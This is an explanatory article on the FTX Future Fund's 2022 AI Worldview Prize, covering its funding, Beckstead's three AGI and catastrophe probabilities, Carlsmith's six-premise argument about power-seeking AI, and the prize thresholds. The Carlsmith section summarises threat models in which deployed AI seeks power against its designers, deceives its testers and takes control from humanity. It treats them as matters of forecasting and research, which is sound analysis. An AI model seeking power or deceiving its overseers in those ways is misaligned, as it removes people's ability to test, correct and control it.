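# The FTX Future Fund AI Worldview Prize and its cancellation

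## The fund behind the prize and why it offered one

The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize was a writing competition about how soon artificial intelligence might transform the world and how likely that transformation is to end in disaster. Its sponsor, the FTX Future Fund, was a philanthropic fund financed by the people who ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 23 September 2022, the fund's team (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues) published three probabilities about AI in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) and promised up to $1.5 million for a published argument that moved one of those probabilities far enough. They planned to take entries until 23 December, but FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, before anyone had won.

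### The fund, its money and its team

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and chief executive, had pledged to give away his entire fortune, once estimated at $22 billion or more (Kahn, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, 2022). He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good, and he often told journalists that he had gone into finance only to have more to give. Most of the money in his charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, came from him. Three other executives also made major contributions, according to Blockworks (*FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*): Caroline Ellison, who jointly ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh of FTX.

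The Future Fund was the part of the foundation that worked on the long-term future. The thinking behind it is usually called longtermism, which holds that the people who may live in coming centuries vastly outnumber those alive now, so an event that cuts off their future is about the worst thing that can happen. Around the launch in February 2022, Bankman-Fried compared the billions of people alive today with the trillions who could follow them. A donor who reasons this way will pay a lot to lower a small chance of human extinction, and it matters a lot to that donor whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand.

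The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the launch statement in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). The team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. It wanted projects that could grow to usefully spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its list of interests began with the safe development of AI and also included catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth and relations between great powers.

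Very few people made these decisions. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, another grantmaker close to effective altruism, where he oversaw much of the work on global catastrophic risks. He moved to the FTX Foundation in November 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry *Nick Beckstead*. The launch statement also named Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Marginal Revolution credited as a driving force behind the fund; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Kahn describes MacAskill as an adviser to the fund. Avital Balwit joined by the end of June. These five signed the prize announcement.

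The fund awarded money quickly. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, roughly four months after the launch. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), Howcroft found the same totals in archived copies of the fund's deleted website and reported them as money spent. Kahn gives a figure of $160 million awarded by 1 September. "Awarded" is the safer word, because not all of the money had been paid out when FTX collapsed. The fund offered $7.5 million to the research site Our World in Data, but the site's trustees turned it down after their own checks. A Cambridge doctoral student whom Howcroft interviewed was still waiting for his $158,000 at the time of the collapse.

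The June figures also show how little of the money had so far gone to AI, and who had chosen the grants:

| How the fund found the grant | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting (outsiders with budgets from the fund) | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total (rounded, as the fund gave it) | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

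About 15% of the money went to AI, less than went to biological risk ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). The fund's own staff had picked only one AI grant. So when the team wrote in September that its beliefs about AI steered hundreds of millions of dollars, it was referring mostly to money it had not yet given.

### A fund that ran experiments on giving

Beckstead and colleagues described their main objective for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". The first two tests, shown in the table's first two rows, were regranting and an open call. In regranting, the fund gave more than 100 people discretionary budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and generally approved the grants they recommended after checking for harm and conflicts of interest. In the open call, anyone could apply within a three-week window. More than 1,700 people or groups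 applied, and the fund backed 4% of them.

The team liked regranting best, because most of those grants went to people and projects it would not otherwise have known about. The open call disappointed the team, which had hoped that founders from neighbouring circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, would propose new projects, but few did. The team judged that its other activities produced more than twice as much value as the open call for the same amount of time. It also learned less than it had hoped from a competition for project ideas and several public suggestion forms, including one for proposing prizes.

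(Some readers thought the open call had been too short to show much. One asked how anybody with a full-time job, and no existing ties to effective altruism, could have worked up a fundable project in three weeks.)

Prizes came next on the list, and the team had already drafted some by June. It had also paid for contests that other people ran, including a $900,000 blogging prize and a $100,000 prize fund for criticism of effective altruism. In the AI contest, unlike these, the fund invited people to challenge its own beliefs.

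### The terms of the questions

Five terms carry most of the weight in what follows.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, and the team defined it through an economic thought experiment. In the imagined scenario, for every job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, about $50,000 for a full working year, and entire companies run with AI managers and workers. Under the prize's definition, AGI exists once AI systems change the world as profoundly as they would in that scenario. AI could therefore qualify even if people kept some jobs, such as giving emotional support. AI that automated scientific and technological research would probably qualify too, and AI that caused human extinction would qualify automatically, regardless of measured economic growth.

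That last provision left some cases unclear. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where the team posted the announcement, a reader asked whether AGI would count as having arrived if a person used a narrow AI tool to design a virus that killed everyone. Beckstead replied that he would not count that case, but would probably count one where the AI itself formed the intention, developed the pathogen and released it without human direction, even if that AI could not yet match the economic output of full automation.

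*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues objectives its developers did not intend. The team feared that such a system might seek power and leave humans with little or no influence over the future. It saw a separate danger in AI that obeys its owners, who use it to dominate everyone else. The team listed both dangers among its core concerns, but its prize question about catastrophe covered only loss of control to the AI.

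An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity could have become. People could live through the second kind, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The second half of the definition is much vaguer than the first. One reader pointed out on the Forum that the team had not given a baseline for measuring a drastic loss.

A *subjective probability* is a person's degree of belief, which the team defined through betting. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance should regard $20 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and should be about equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Such a probability is a judgement, and Beckstead and colleagues stated that theirs did not come from detailed published models with strong empirical confirmation. Nobody would be around to collect on a bet on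 extinction, so a reader suggested imagining an observer outside this world who places the bet, and Beckstead agreed that he meant roughly that.

A *superforecaster* is someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most evidence for this skill comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and the team acknowledged this limit when it gave a panel of superforecasters a role in the judging.

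### Looking for its own mistakes

The team considered AI the development most likely to alter humanity's course this century. It also thought that its reasons for funding work on AI depended on several very difficult judgement calls, and that other people had scrutinised these too little. It saw three ways in which it might be wrong:

- The whole concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow".
- The fund might need to concentrate on AI even more than it did.
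- The concern might be broadly right while the fund worked on the wrong parts of the problem.

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they strongly suspected at least one of these was true. Funders do not often publish such suspicions about a top priority. The team wanted to find out quickly because the answer would change where the fund's money went. Offering $1.5 million made sense because it was 1.5% of the $100 million minimum the fund planned to give away in its first year, and a correct answer could have redirected far more than the prize amount.

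The contest did not suit all three worries equally well, though. A good argument that AI is a sideshow should lower the fund's probabilities, and a good argument that the fund was too relaxed should raise them. But an argument that the fund should work on different aspects of AI might not change any of the three numbers. A reader raised this on the Forum and concluded that such an argument could not win. Beckstead did not dispute this. He replied that the prize was an experiment, that others might follow if it went well, and that the team had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. The smaller awards, for work that most informed the fund's overall view, may have left some room for this kind of entry, but the large ones left very little.

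### Testing prizes as a way to give money away

The second reason for the contest, which was not specific to AI, was that a prize can go to someone the funder has never heard of. A grant pays for work in advance, so the funder has to guess who will do it well, whereas a prize pays for a result. This appealed to a team whose open call had brought in fewer new founders than it wanted. When a reader asked how likely it was that anyone would win, someone from the fund replied that the team was very unsure and hoped to hear from a wider range of people than usual.

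If the prize produced knowledge that changed their priorities, Beckstead and colleagues would count this as strong evidence for prizes. If it did not, that "could be an update against" prizes, depending on how things played out. They were right to hedge, because a contest can leave a funder's priorities unchanged when the funder's beliefs are already correct, the deadline is too short, or the right people never hear of it.

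Beckstead tried to find such problems in advance by asking Forum readers to complete a sentence saying that the foundation would not get submissions that changed its mind, but would have got them if only it had done something differently. He suggested endings such as a longer window, larger prizes, other judges, better advertising and a clearer account of the fund's views. One reader described a bad outcome in which entrants would attack arguments the fund did not hold, nobody would win, and the fund would take the unclaimed prize money as strong evidence that it had been right.

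The team said it could have begun with smaller prizes but chose large ones because it wanted a decisive test. Large awards at least weaken the excuse that the money was too small to be worth anyone's trouble. Awards started at $15,000, and the largest, $1.5 million, was available for two of the three questions. The team set no overall total.

The size of the awards was also meant to give experts a reason to engage. People sometimes told the team that speculation about the future of AI was plainly foolish, and that real experts could easily explain the errors but could not be bothered to do so. If the experts responded with a refutation, the fund would learn something important, and if they did not, the claim that they could easily provide one would look weaker.

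How much weaker is debatable. A commenter on the Forum argued that these experts were unusually poor candidates for such a contest. They would tend to think badly of the fund's reasoning in general, and so doubt that it could change its mind. They would also disagree with it on so many points that they could not tell which objection would persuade it. An expert with a good refutation might still decide against three months of unpaid work for a prize awarded at the fund's discretion.

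## The three probabilities and how they were reached

Beckstead and colleagues offered the prize money for changes to three probabilities:

| Proposition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Given that someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will go extinct, or will drastically curtail its future potential, because it loses control of AGI | 15% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% |

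The team wrote the first probability as "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI)", where the vertical bar means "given" and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. The 15% therefore applies only if AGI arrives by 2070.

The team explained in a footnote that the numbers were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the fund's donors. One reader found it odd to spend so much on changing one person's mind when the same money could reward arguments that persuade many people, and asked whether Beckstead controlled all the fund's money. One practical reason to use one person's numbers is that five signatories with five different probabilities would have given entrants no single threshold to meet. But entrants then had to work out how Beckstead thought.

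The betting definition of probability works better for the two AGI dates than for the 15%. Beckstead's imagined bettor outside the world lets the definition cover extinction, but nobody can actually place that bet, so no market price can test the 15%. A reader noted that loans repaid only if the world survives could also mislead, since AGI might drastically change what money is worth. People can bet on AGI by 2043, however, and in most futures someone will be around to settle the bet.

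### What counts as AGI and as catastrophe

Under the prize's definition, AGI would have arrived once AI caused as much change as full automation of human jobs would. The team guessed that this change would be large, but let entrants make their own assumption. An entrant who expected full automation to change fairly little could therefore count AGI as having arrived even without much upheaval.

Over the following weeks, Beckstead ruled in the comments on several borderline cases that readers had raised. One reader asked whether the timeline figures assumed that AI would not be held back by things like government policy, a conflict over AI or the developers' own caution. Beckstead replied that the figures were unconditional. The 20% and the 60% already include the chance that governments delay or stop AGI, so a good argument that they will is also an argument for lower numbers.

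Another reader described two futures that go wrong without any obvious disaster. In one, AGI locks humanity into a world that is wonderful by today's standards but has at most 1% of the value humanity could have achieved. Beckstead ruled that this counts towards the 15%. In the other, AGI faithfully follows somebody's values, but those values contain a mistake, such as giving no weight to animal suffering. The mistake becomes permanent, and the future has no value or negative value. Beckstead said this "would be a really big deal!" but ruled that it does not count.

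The 15% probability covers much more than extinction, including worlds whose inhabitants might never notice that anything had gone wrong. It also excludes some terrible futures because the AI in them did what its owner wanted.

A third reader warned that he could exploit the word "extinct". If a nuclear war is fairly likely before 2070 anyway, an entrant could attribute the whole risk to AI, because armies will by then rely on AI for intelligence and perhaps for control of weapons, so AGI will be among the causes. The proposition's wording rules out most such claims because it requires that the catastrophe happen because humans lose control of AGI. A war that generals start on an AI's advice would not normally qualify, but a war that an AI system starts by launching missiles on its own is harder to classify.

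The fund's own spending also complicates the 15% estimate. One commenter pointed out that the fund existed partly to reduce this risk, so a high estimate should lead to more spending on safety, which should lower the estimate.

### Carlsmith's six premises and the 15%

Beckstead cited one main source for the risk from AGI, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Carlsmith first made public in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable", though he thought the final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. When a reader complained that he could not tell which beliefs drove Beckstead's estimate, Beckstead referred him back to the paper and asked for either an explanation of how its probabilities should differ or another set of propositions with their own probabilities, and several entrants later supplied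 one or the other.

Carlsmith considers what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities (they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy), they plan in pursuit of objectives, and they understand strategically what gaining or losing power would mean for their plans. He breaks the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

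| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power against their designers' intentions and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
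| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 account for much of the reduction. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers need only one that behaves well under the conditions it will actually encounter. He also thought ordinary testing would expose many problems beforehand, unless the system deceived its testers. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. People might still organize an effective response at that point.

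The product, about 5%, allows for the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, so it is not comparable with Beckstead's 15%. Dividing 5.1% by the first premise's 65% probability gives about 7.9%, the estimate assuming that such systems can be built by then. This is roughly half of Beckstead's figure and within a percentage point of the 7% at which he would have owed someone $500,000.

Several adjustments narrow the gap. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all six premises, which brings the conditional figure to between 9% and 11%. His first premise also requires only that people *could* build the systems, whereas the prize's condition is that AGI exists, and the risk must be higher once somebody has built it. Finally, he counts only catastrophes before 2070, while the prize's proposition sets a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe.

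Carlsmith made the biggest adjustment himself in May 2022, when he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. A commenter on the Forum divided this by his earlier 65% for premise 1 and got more than 15%, which almost exactly matches Beckstead's figure. The match is uncertain because Carlsmith gave no new numbers for the separate premises. If his probability for premise 1, that APS systems were coming, had also risen to 80%, an overall 10% would imply only 12.5%.

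Both figures are too rough to justify a decimal place. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A long chain of premises can also bias the answer downwards, since people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. To check for this, he compressed the argument into three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. One reader commented on the Forum post that presented the work, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that none will happen before 2070, which seemed to him like an awful lot of confidence.

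Carlsmith also worried that he mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were already concerned about it. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Beckstead for guidance and support throughout the investigation. Because Beckstead had helped guide the work, his agreement with Carlsmith is weak confirmation.

### The sources for the two dates

Beckstead described his estimate for the next twenty years as a blend of "intuitive models". He had long believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains do. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades and was less sure about the decades after that, so he thought AGI was somewhat more likely to arrive earlier than later. Progress in deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument he had seen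 for such an early date had persuaded him much. Most of the quantitative support for his estimate came from two Open Philanthropy reports.

The first probability comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), in which Tom Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since learned only how much effort went into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After N years of failure, it gives success in the next year a chance of 1/(N + 2). After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%. But the formula also implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which Davidson considers far too high. By comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he settles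 on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which changes the yearly chance to 1/(N + 300) and lowers the total by 2036 to about 4%. The total rises to 8% if he measures effort in researchers' working years, or 15% if he uses computing power, because both were growing fast and each calendar year therefore counted as more attempts. Weighting these versions together, and reserving some probability for AGI being impossible, he reaches about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

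In the Forum summary of his work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Davidson warned that his method ignores how good current AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, so the 8% was not his full opinion. The estimate also falls as years pass without AGI. Davidson told a reader that if 2028 ended without AGI, the 8% for 2036 would drop to about 4%. Beckstead used the work as Davidson intended, as a starting point before considering other evidence. That evidence must have raised his estimate considerably, because his figure for 2100 is 60%, while Davidson's central figure is 20% and his high one is 35%.

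Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* contrasts Davidson's method with that of his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Davidson deliberately leaves out how AI works, while Cotra starts from it and uses an analogy with the human brain to forecast when transformative AI will first appear. She combined that analogy with trends in how machine-learning systems improve as they grow, and Carlsmith reports the result as a chance of more than 65% by 2070. Beckstead drew on her work when considering how much computing power AGI will need. He began his own answer with "I dunno", then spread his probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from the computation of one human brain to a few orders of magnitude below that of all of evolution. He thought Cotra, who had studied the matter much more deeply, had reached a similar conclusion, and he noted that she had since moved her forecast earlier.

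These probabilities were low compared with some other forecasts. In April 2021, according to Carlsmith, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave very different answers depending on how the question was worded. They put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 at over 30% or over 50%, but the chance of fully automated labour by the same year at 3% or 10%. These questions all use different definitions, so the forecasts are only loosely comparable with the prize's. Several Forum readers also thought Beckstead's figures were too low, and one called 60% by 2100 "really low".

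### Do the two dates fit together?

Beckstead summed up his beliefs about timing as a "roughly trapezoidal" distribution. The probability he gave to AGI arriving in a particular year declines gradually from 2022 to 2100, when it is about half what it was at the start. The rest of his probability lies in a long tail after 2100, for worlds where data or hardware fall short, technology stagnates, or AGI is hard for reasons he had not thought of.

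Beckstead offered a possible explanation for the graph's shape, though he was surer of the shape than of the explanation. If computing power and other inputs grow exponentially, and progress towards AGI depends on their logarithm, then every tenfold increase brings the same amount of progress and takes the same number of years. AGI is then equally likely to arrive in any given year, so the graph is flat. An expected slowdown in the growth of inputs tilts it downwards, and so does a growing suspicion, as the years pass without AGI, that the problem is harder than it seemed.

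The shape can be checked against his two dates with a calculation reconstructed from his description, which he did not publish himself. The announcement came out 77.3 years before 1 January 2100. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving falls in a straight line to half its starting value over that time, and the total chance is 60%, the yearly chance must start at about 1.04% and end at about 0.52%. The chance that AGI has arrived is then 0.8x − 0.2x², where x is the fraction of the period that has passed. On 1 January 2043, x is 0.262.

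| Date | Chance of AGI by then (reconstructed) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2036 | 14% | Davidson: 8% |
| 1 January 2043 | 20% | Beckstead's stated figure: 20% |
| 1 January 2070 | 41% | Carlsmith's premise 1: 65%; Cotra: over 65% |
| 1 January 2100 | 60% | Fixed at Beckstead's stated figure |

The fit at 2043 is very close (19.6% before rounding). A flat line with the same total gives 16% by 2043, which is too low, and one that falls to zero by 2100 gives 27%, which is too high. The two timeline numbers therefore reflect a single consistent belief, and an entrant who changed one would have had good reason to expect the other to change too.

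In the announcement, Beckstead and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070, but gave no probability that it would. The row for 2070 gives that probability as 41%, so the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then leads to catastrophe is 41% × 15%, or about 6%. This is a little above Carlsmith's original 5%, which fits Beckstead's remark that Carlsmith's bottom line was perhaps somewhat low. Beckstead was less confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive by 2070, but more worried about what would happen if it did.

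The gap with Cotra is larger than you would expect from Beckstead's praise for her work. If he agreed with her about how much computing power AGI needs, he must have been more doubtful than she was about how soon anyone would have that much, or whether it would be enough.

### The reviews that had already appeared

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist, who doubted that dismissive experts would enter the contest, had a more specific complaint about the sources. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of its reports, and he thought several of the reviewers had rejected the reasoning. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had still written that the reviews left him more convinced than before, and the Future Fund now cited the same reports. Nostalgebraist thought experts would be much more likely to enter if the fund explained why those criticisms had not changed its view.

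He gave two examples, both by Davidson. The first was the report that gave the 8% estimate. He thought all three of its reviews were so negative that nobody who agreed with them would use the report to guide decisions. The second was a report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, on the order of 30% a year. Of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version, Ben Jones considered such growth very unlikely, and Dietrich Vollrath put its probability at "Like 0% low".

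Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review and that nostalgebraist had made the reviewers sound harsher than they were. He argued that two of the three reviews of the 8% estimate objected to its precision and to the use of a single probability, without claiming it was too high or too low. One of those reviewers, Joe Halpern, had called it the most serious attempt he had seen at the question. On growth, Davidson agreed that Jones and Vollrath gave much lower probabilities than he did, but pointed out that Jones had also praised the report as balanced and clear.

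The reviewers' comments mostly support what Davidson said about the two reviews he named. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser complained that 7.3% was far too exact for such a vague question and wanted a wider range. Halpern disliked expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. A single probability doesn't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one nobody has examined, because both get 50%. These are reasons to treat the 8% as tentative, and Beckstead arguably did so by combining it with several other considerations.

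The third review, by the economist Robin Hanson, raises a more serious objection, which Davidson's reply did not address. Davidson's model gives each successive year a slightly smaller chance than the one before. Hanson argued that if the true probabilities are instead concentrated around some later period, the model will be least accurate for the earliest years. He would therefore trust it to estimate a median date but not the small chance of an early arrival. Beckstead supported his figure for the next twenty years with an estimate of the second kind, the 8% chance by 2036.

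The economists' doubts about growth affect the three probabilities less than nostalgebraist implied. The prize's definition requires AGI to transform the world only as much as full automation would, however much that is. Somebody could therefore accept Vollrath's near-zero chance of explosive growth and still expect AGI by 2043. They would expect AGI to matter less, but none of the three probabilities measures how much it matters.

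Nostalgebraist had also addressed the request to the fund, but Davidson could answer only for himself. Entrants could learn from his published responses why he had not changed his mind, but not why Beckstead had not changed his. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five who signed the announcement, had reviewed the growth report and, by nostalgebraist's account, found little to disagree with.

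## What the prize paid for

The largest awards depended on how far an entry moved one of Beckstead's three probabilities, and the smaller ones on how useful the fund found the work. Beckstead and colleagues published this schedule:

| Award | What earned it |
|---|---|
| $1.5 million | Moving the 15% risk figure, or the 20% figure for AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75% |
| $500,000 | Moving the risk figure to 7% or 35%, the 2043 figure to 10% or 45%, or the 60% figure for 2100 to 30% |
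| $200,000 | The new canonical reference on one of the questions |
| $200,000 | The canonical critique of the fund's position on one of the questions |
| $50,000 each, at least three awards | The analyses that most informed the fund's overall view |
| $15,000 each, three to ten awards | The next most promising entries |

The fund also promised, at its discretion, "prizes of intermediate size for intermediate updates". This most naturally refers to a move that ended between two thresholds, such as raising the risk figure from 15% to 50%, but it could also cover a move that reached no threshold. The panel of superforecasters could recommend further awards for entries the fund had passed over, including $200,000 or more for one entry on each question.

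The canonical prizes were for work that people would turn to first on a question, even if it did not move a probability past a threshold. The team listed earlier works that would have won, among them Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith that Beckstead had drawn on. It said that critiques by Robin Hanson (2011), Holden Karnofsky (2012) and Ben Garfinkel (2021) "might have qualified". An improved version of an earlier winner would not count unless the new material deserved a prize on its own. The team said it would prefer something brief, although several of its examples are very long. As an indication of the standard for the threshold prizes, Beckstead said that none of the reviews of Carlsmith's work would have won a large prize, although he had found them helpful to varying degrees.

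The fund promised to give three awards of $50,000 and three of $15,000, a total of $195,000, even if nobody changed its mind. It reserved the right to give fewer of these if somebody won a larger prize. But the smallest larger prize with a stated size was $200,000, so even one would have exceeded the $195,000 minimum.

The fund would also pay at most one prize in each of the largest categories, to the most convincing piece, and would split it if two tied. If one person's research moved several probabilities, the fund could pay only the largest prize. This second rule mattered most for the two dates, because both lower thresholds were exactly half of Beckstead's figures. An entrant who persuaded him that AGI was half as likely in every year of the century would have reached 10% for 2043 and 30% for 2100 with the same argument, but might have collected $500,000 only once.

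The 2100 figure had no upper line. An entrant who thought AGI almost certain this century had to argue about 2043 instead.

### Measuring the distance to each line

Percentage points are a poor measure of how hard it is to change a belief. Going from 50% to 51% takes hardly any evidence, while going from 98% to 99% takes evidence strong enough to halve the remaining doubt. Log-odds are a better measure. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 15% is odds of 15 to 85. One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds or halves them. The distance between two probabilities in bits is the number of doublings that separates their odds:

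distance = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds), ignoring the sign

From 15% to 35%, the odds rise from 0.176 to 0.538, a factor of about three, which is 1.6 bits. An argument that strong would have to rest on evidence about three times as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The same calculation for every line gives:

| Move | Prize | Distance in bits | Prize per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
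| Risk: 15% to 7% | $500,000 | 1.2 | $407,000 |
| Risk: 15% to 35% | $500,000 | 1.6 | $311,000 |
| Risk: 15% to 3% | $1.5 million | 2.5 | $597,000 |
| Risk: 15% to 75% | $1.5 million | 4.1 | $367,000 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% to 10% | $500,000 | 1.2 | $427,000 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% to 45% | $500,000 | 1.7 | $292,000 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% to 3% | $1.5 million | 3.0 | $498,000 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% to 75% | $1.5 million | 3.6 | $418,000 |
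| AGI by 2100: 60% to 30% | $500,000 | 1.8 | $277,000 |

In every pair of prizes, an optimist needed weaker evidence than a pessimist to win the same amount. The difference was largest for the $1.5 million prizes on risk. Moving the probability from 15% to below 3% required evidence that lowered the odds by a factor of about six, while moving it above 75% required evidence that raised them by a factor of 17.

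The thresholds also treated shifts of similar size differently. An entrant who moved Beckstead from 15% to 30% would have shifted his log-odds by 1.28 bits, slightly more than the 1.23 bits needed to move him to 7%. The move to 7% would have earned $500,000, while any award for the move to 30% was at the fund's discretion.

Beckstead and colleagues never claimed that the thresholds were equally far from the fund's starting probabilities. They described them as positions that would significantly alter the fund's thinking, so they based the prizes on the effect on its decisions rather than on the amount of evidence, which is what bits measure. But entrants had to supply that evidence, so they had reason to care how much each prize required when choosing what to write about.

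### What the fund could expect to learn

Someone who offers money for arguments can't coherently expect the arguments to change their mind in a known direction. If Beckstead had been fairly sure in September that the entries would, on balance, raise his 15% estimate, he would already have had a reason to raise it and should have done so before reading them. For a person with coherent beliefs, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

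This caps the chance of ever reaching a higher line. Let c be the chance that the 15% eventually reaches 35%. Those cases contribute c × 35% to the average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average must be 15%, c can be at most 15/35, or 43%. For the $1.5 million line at 75%, the cap is 15/75, or 20%. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives two examples of the same rule: nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

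The cap on the chance of a downward move is much looser. A fall from 15% to 7% raises the chance of *no* catastrophe from 85% to 93%, so the chance of that fall can be as high as 85/93, or 91%. A person who starts at 15% and reasons well will usually drift down a little and occasionally jump a long way up. If Beckstead had known he would finish at either 7% or 35%, he would have had to put the chance of 7% at five in seven, because 5/7 × 7% plus 2/7 × 35% is 15%. Under the same assumption, the chance of finishing at 10% rather than 45% on AGI by 2043 is also five in seven. So an entrant who shared Beckstead's beliefs and cared only about the money should have looked for reasons to lower the numbers.

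Most of the readers who complained about the numbers wanted them higher. Their view is consistent with the cap, which applies to what Beckstead could expect of his own future beliefs. Greg Colbourn, one of these readers, thought the risk was at least 35% and probably above 75%, so he could reasonably expect good evidence to raise Beckstead's estimate. He was puzzled that the existing literature had not already done so.

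Beckstead invited readers to name existing publications that should have moved his probabilities past one of the prize thresholds, although only new work could win. Zach Stein-Perlman suggested an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power. Stein-Perlman thought it supported at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, above the 45% threshold. If he was right, the fund was offering half a million dollars for a conclusion it could have reached by rereading that essay.

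### Paying by the bit

The sharpest criticism of the schedule came from Nuño Sempere, who wanted the fund to drop the thresholds and pay a fixed sum for each bit by which an entry moved its beliefs. In the comments on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, he listed several ways thresholds could go wrong. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020), a post he co-wrote, had raised a similar problem with tournaments that reward only the top few forecasters, where trying to finish among them is a different goal from trying to be accurate.

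Two entries might move the fund's estimate past a prize threshold only when combined. An argument worth one bit of evidence raises a probability of 15% to 26%, and a second such argument raises it to 41%. The fund would then pay either neither entrant or only the second, who did half the work.

Entries can also cancel each other out, and the winner may then depend on which one the judges read first. Suppose one entry contains two bits of evidence for higher risk and another contains two bits for lower risk. A judge who reads the higher-risk entry first goes from 15% to 41% and then back to 15%, so the first entry crosses a prize threshold and the second only restores the original estimate. If the judge reads them in the opposite order, the estimate falls to 4% and then returns to 15%, and the lower-risk entry is the one that crosses a threshold. If the judge compares only the first and last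 estimates, neither entry wins anything.

Sempere also thought thresholds would discourage entrants. Extra money matters less to someone the more they have, so most people would rather have a certain $50,000 than a 10% chance of $500,000. An entrant who knows good arguments on both sides also has a better chance of winning by publishing only one side, since each concession moves the reader's estimate away from the threshold. Under payment by the bit, the same entrant could present both sides and receive something for each.

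The published rules partly addressed the first of these objections. The fund could give partial credit to several entries that together triggered a prize. It also let entrants combine their own material. David Johnston had several arguments that each answered only part of the question, and he asked to submit about five posts as one entry. Beckstead agreed, as long as a single official post linked to the rest. But the rules did not stop opposing entries from cancelling each other out, or reward writers for including the other side.

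Payment by the bit has a serious weakness of its own because nobody can measure beliefs like these finely enough. Carlsmith's mood-dependent swings between 1% and 10% cover 3.5 bits, more than the move from 15% to 3%. At $300,000 a bit, a change of mood could be worth a million dollars. A swing of that size would make thresholds unreliable too, but smaller fluctuations would not. The team said that one of its reasons for rewarding only large changes was that they are much easier to recognise. It added that large changes would have clearer consequences for its work, and that fewer people aim for them.

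### What a changed mind is worth

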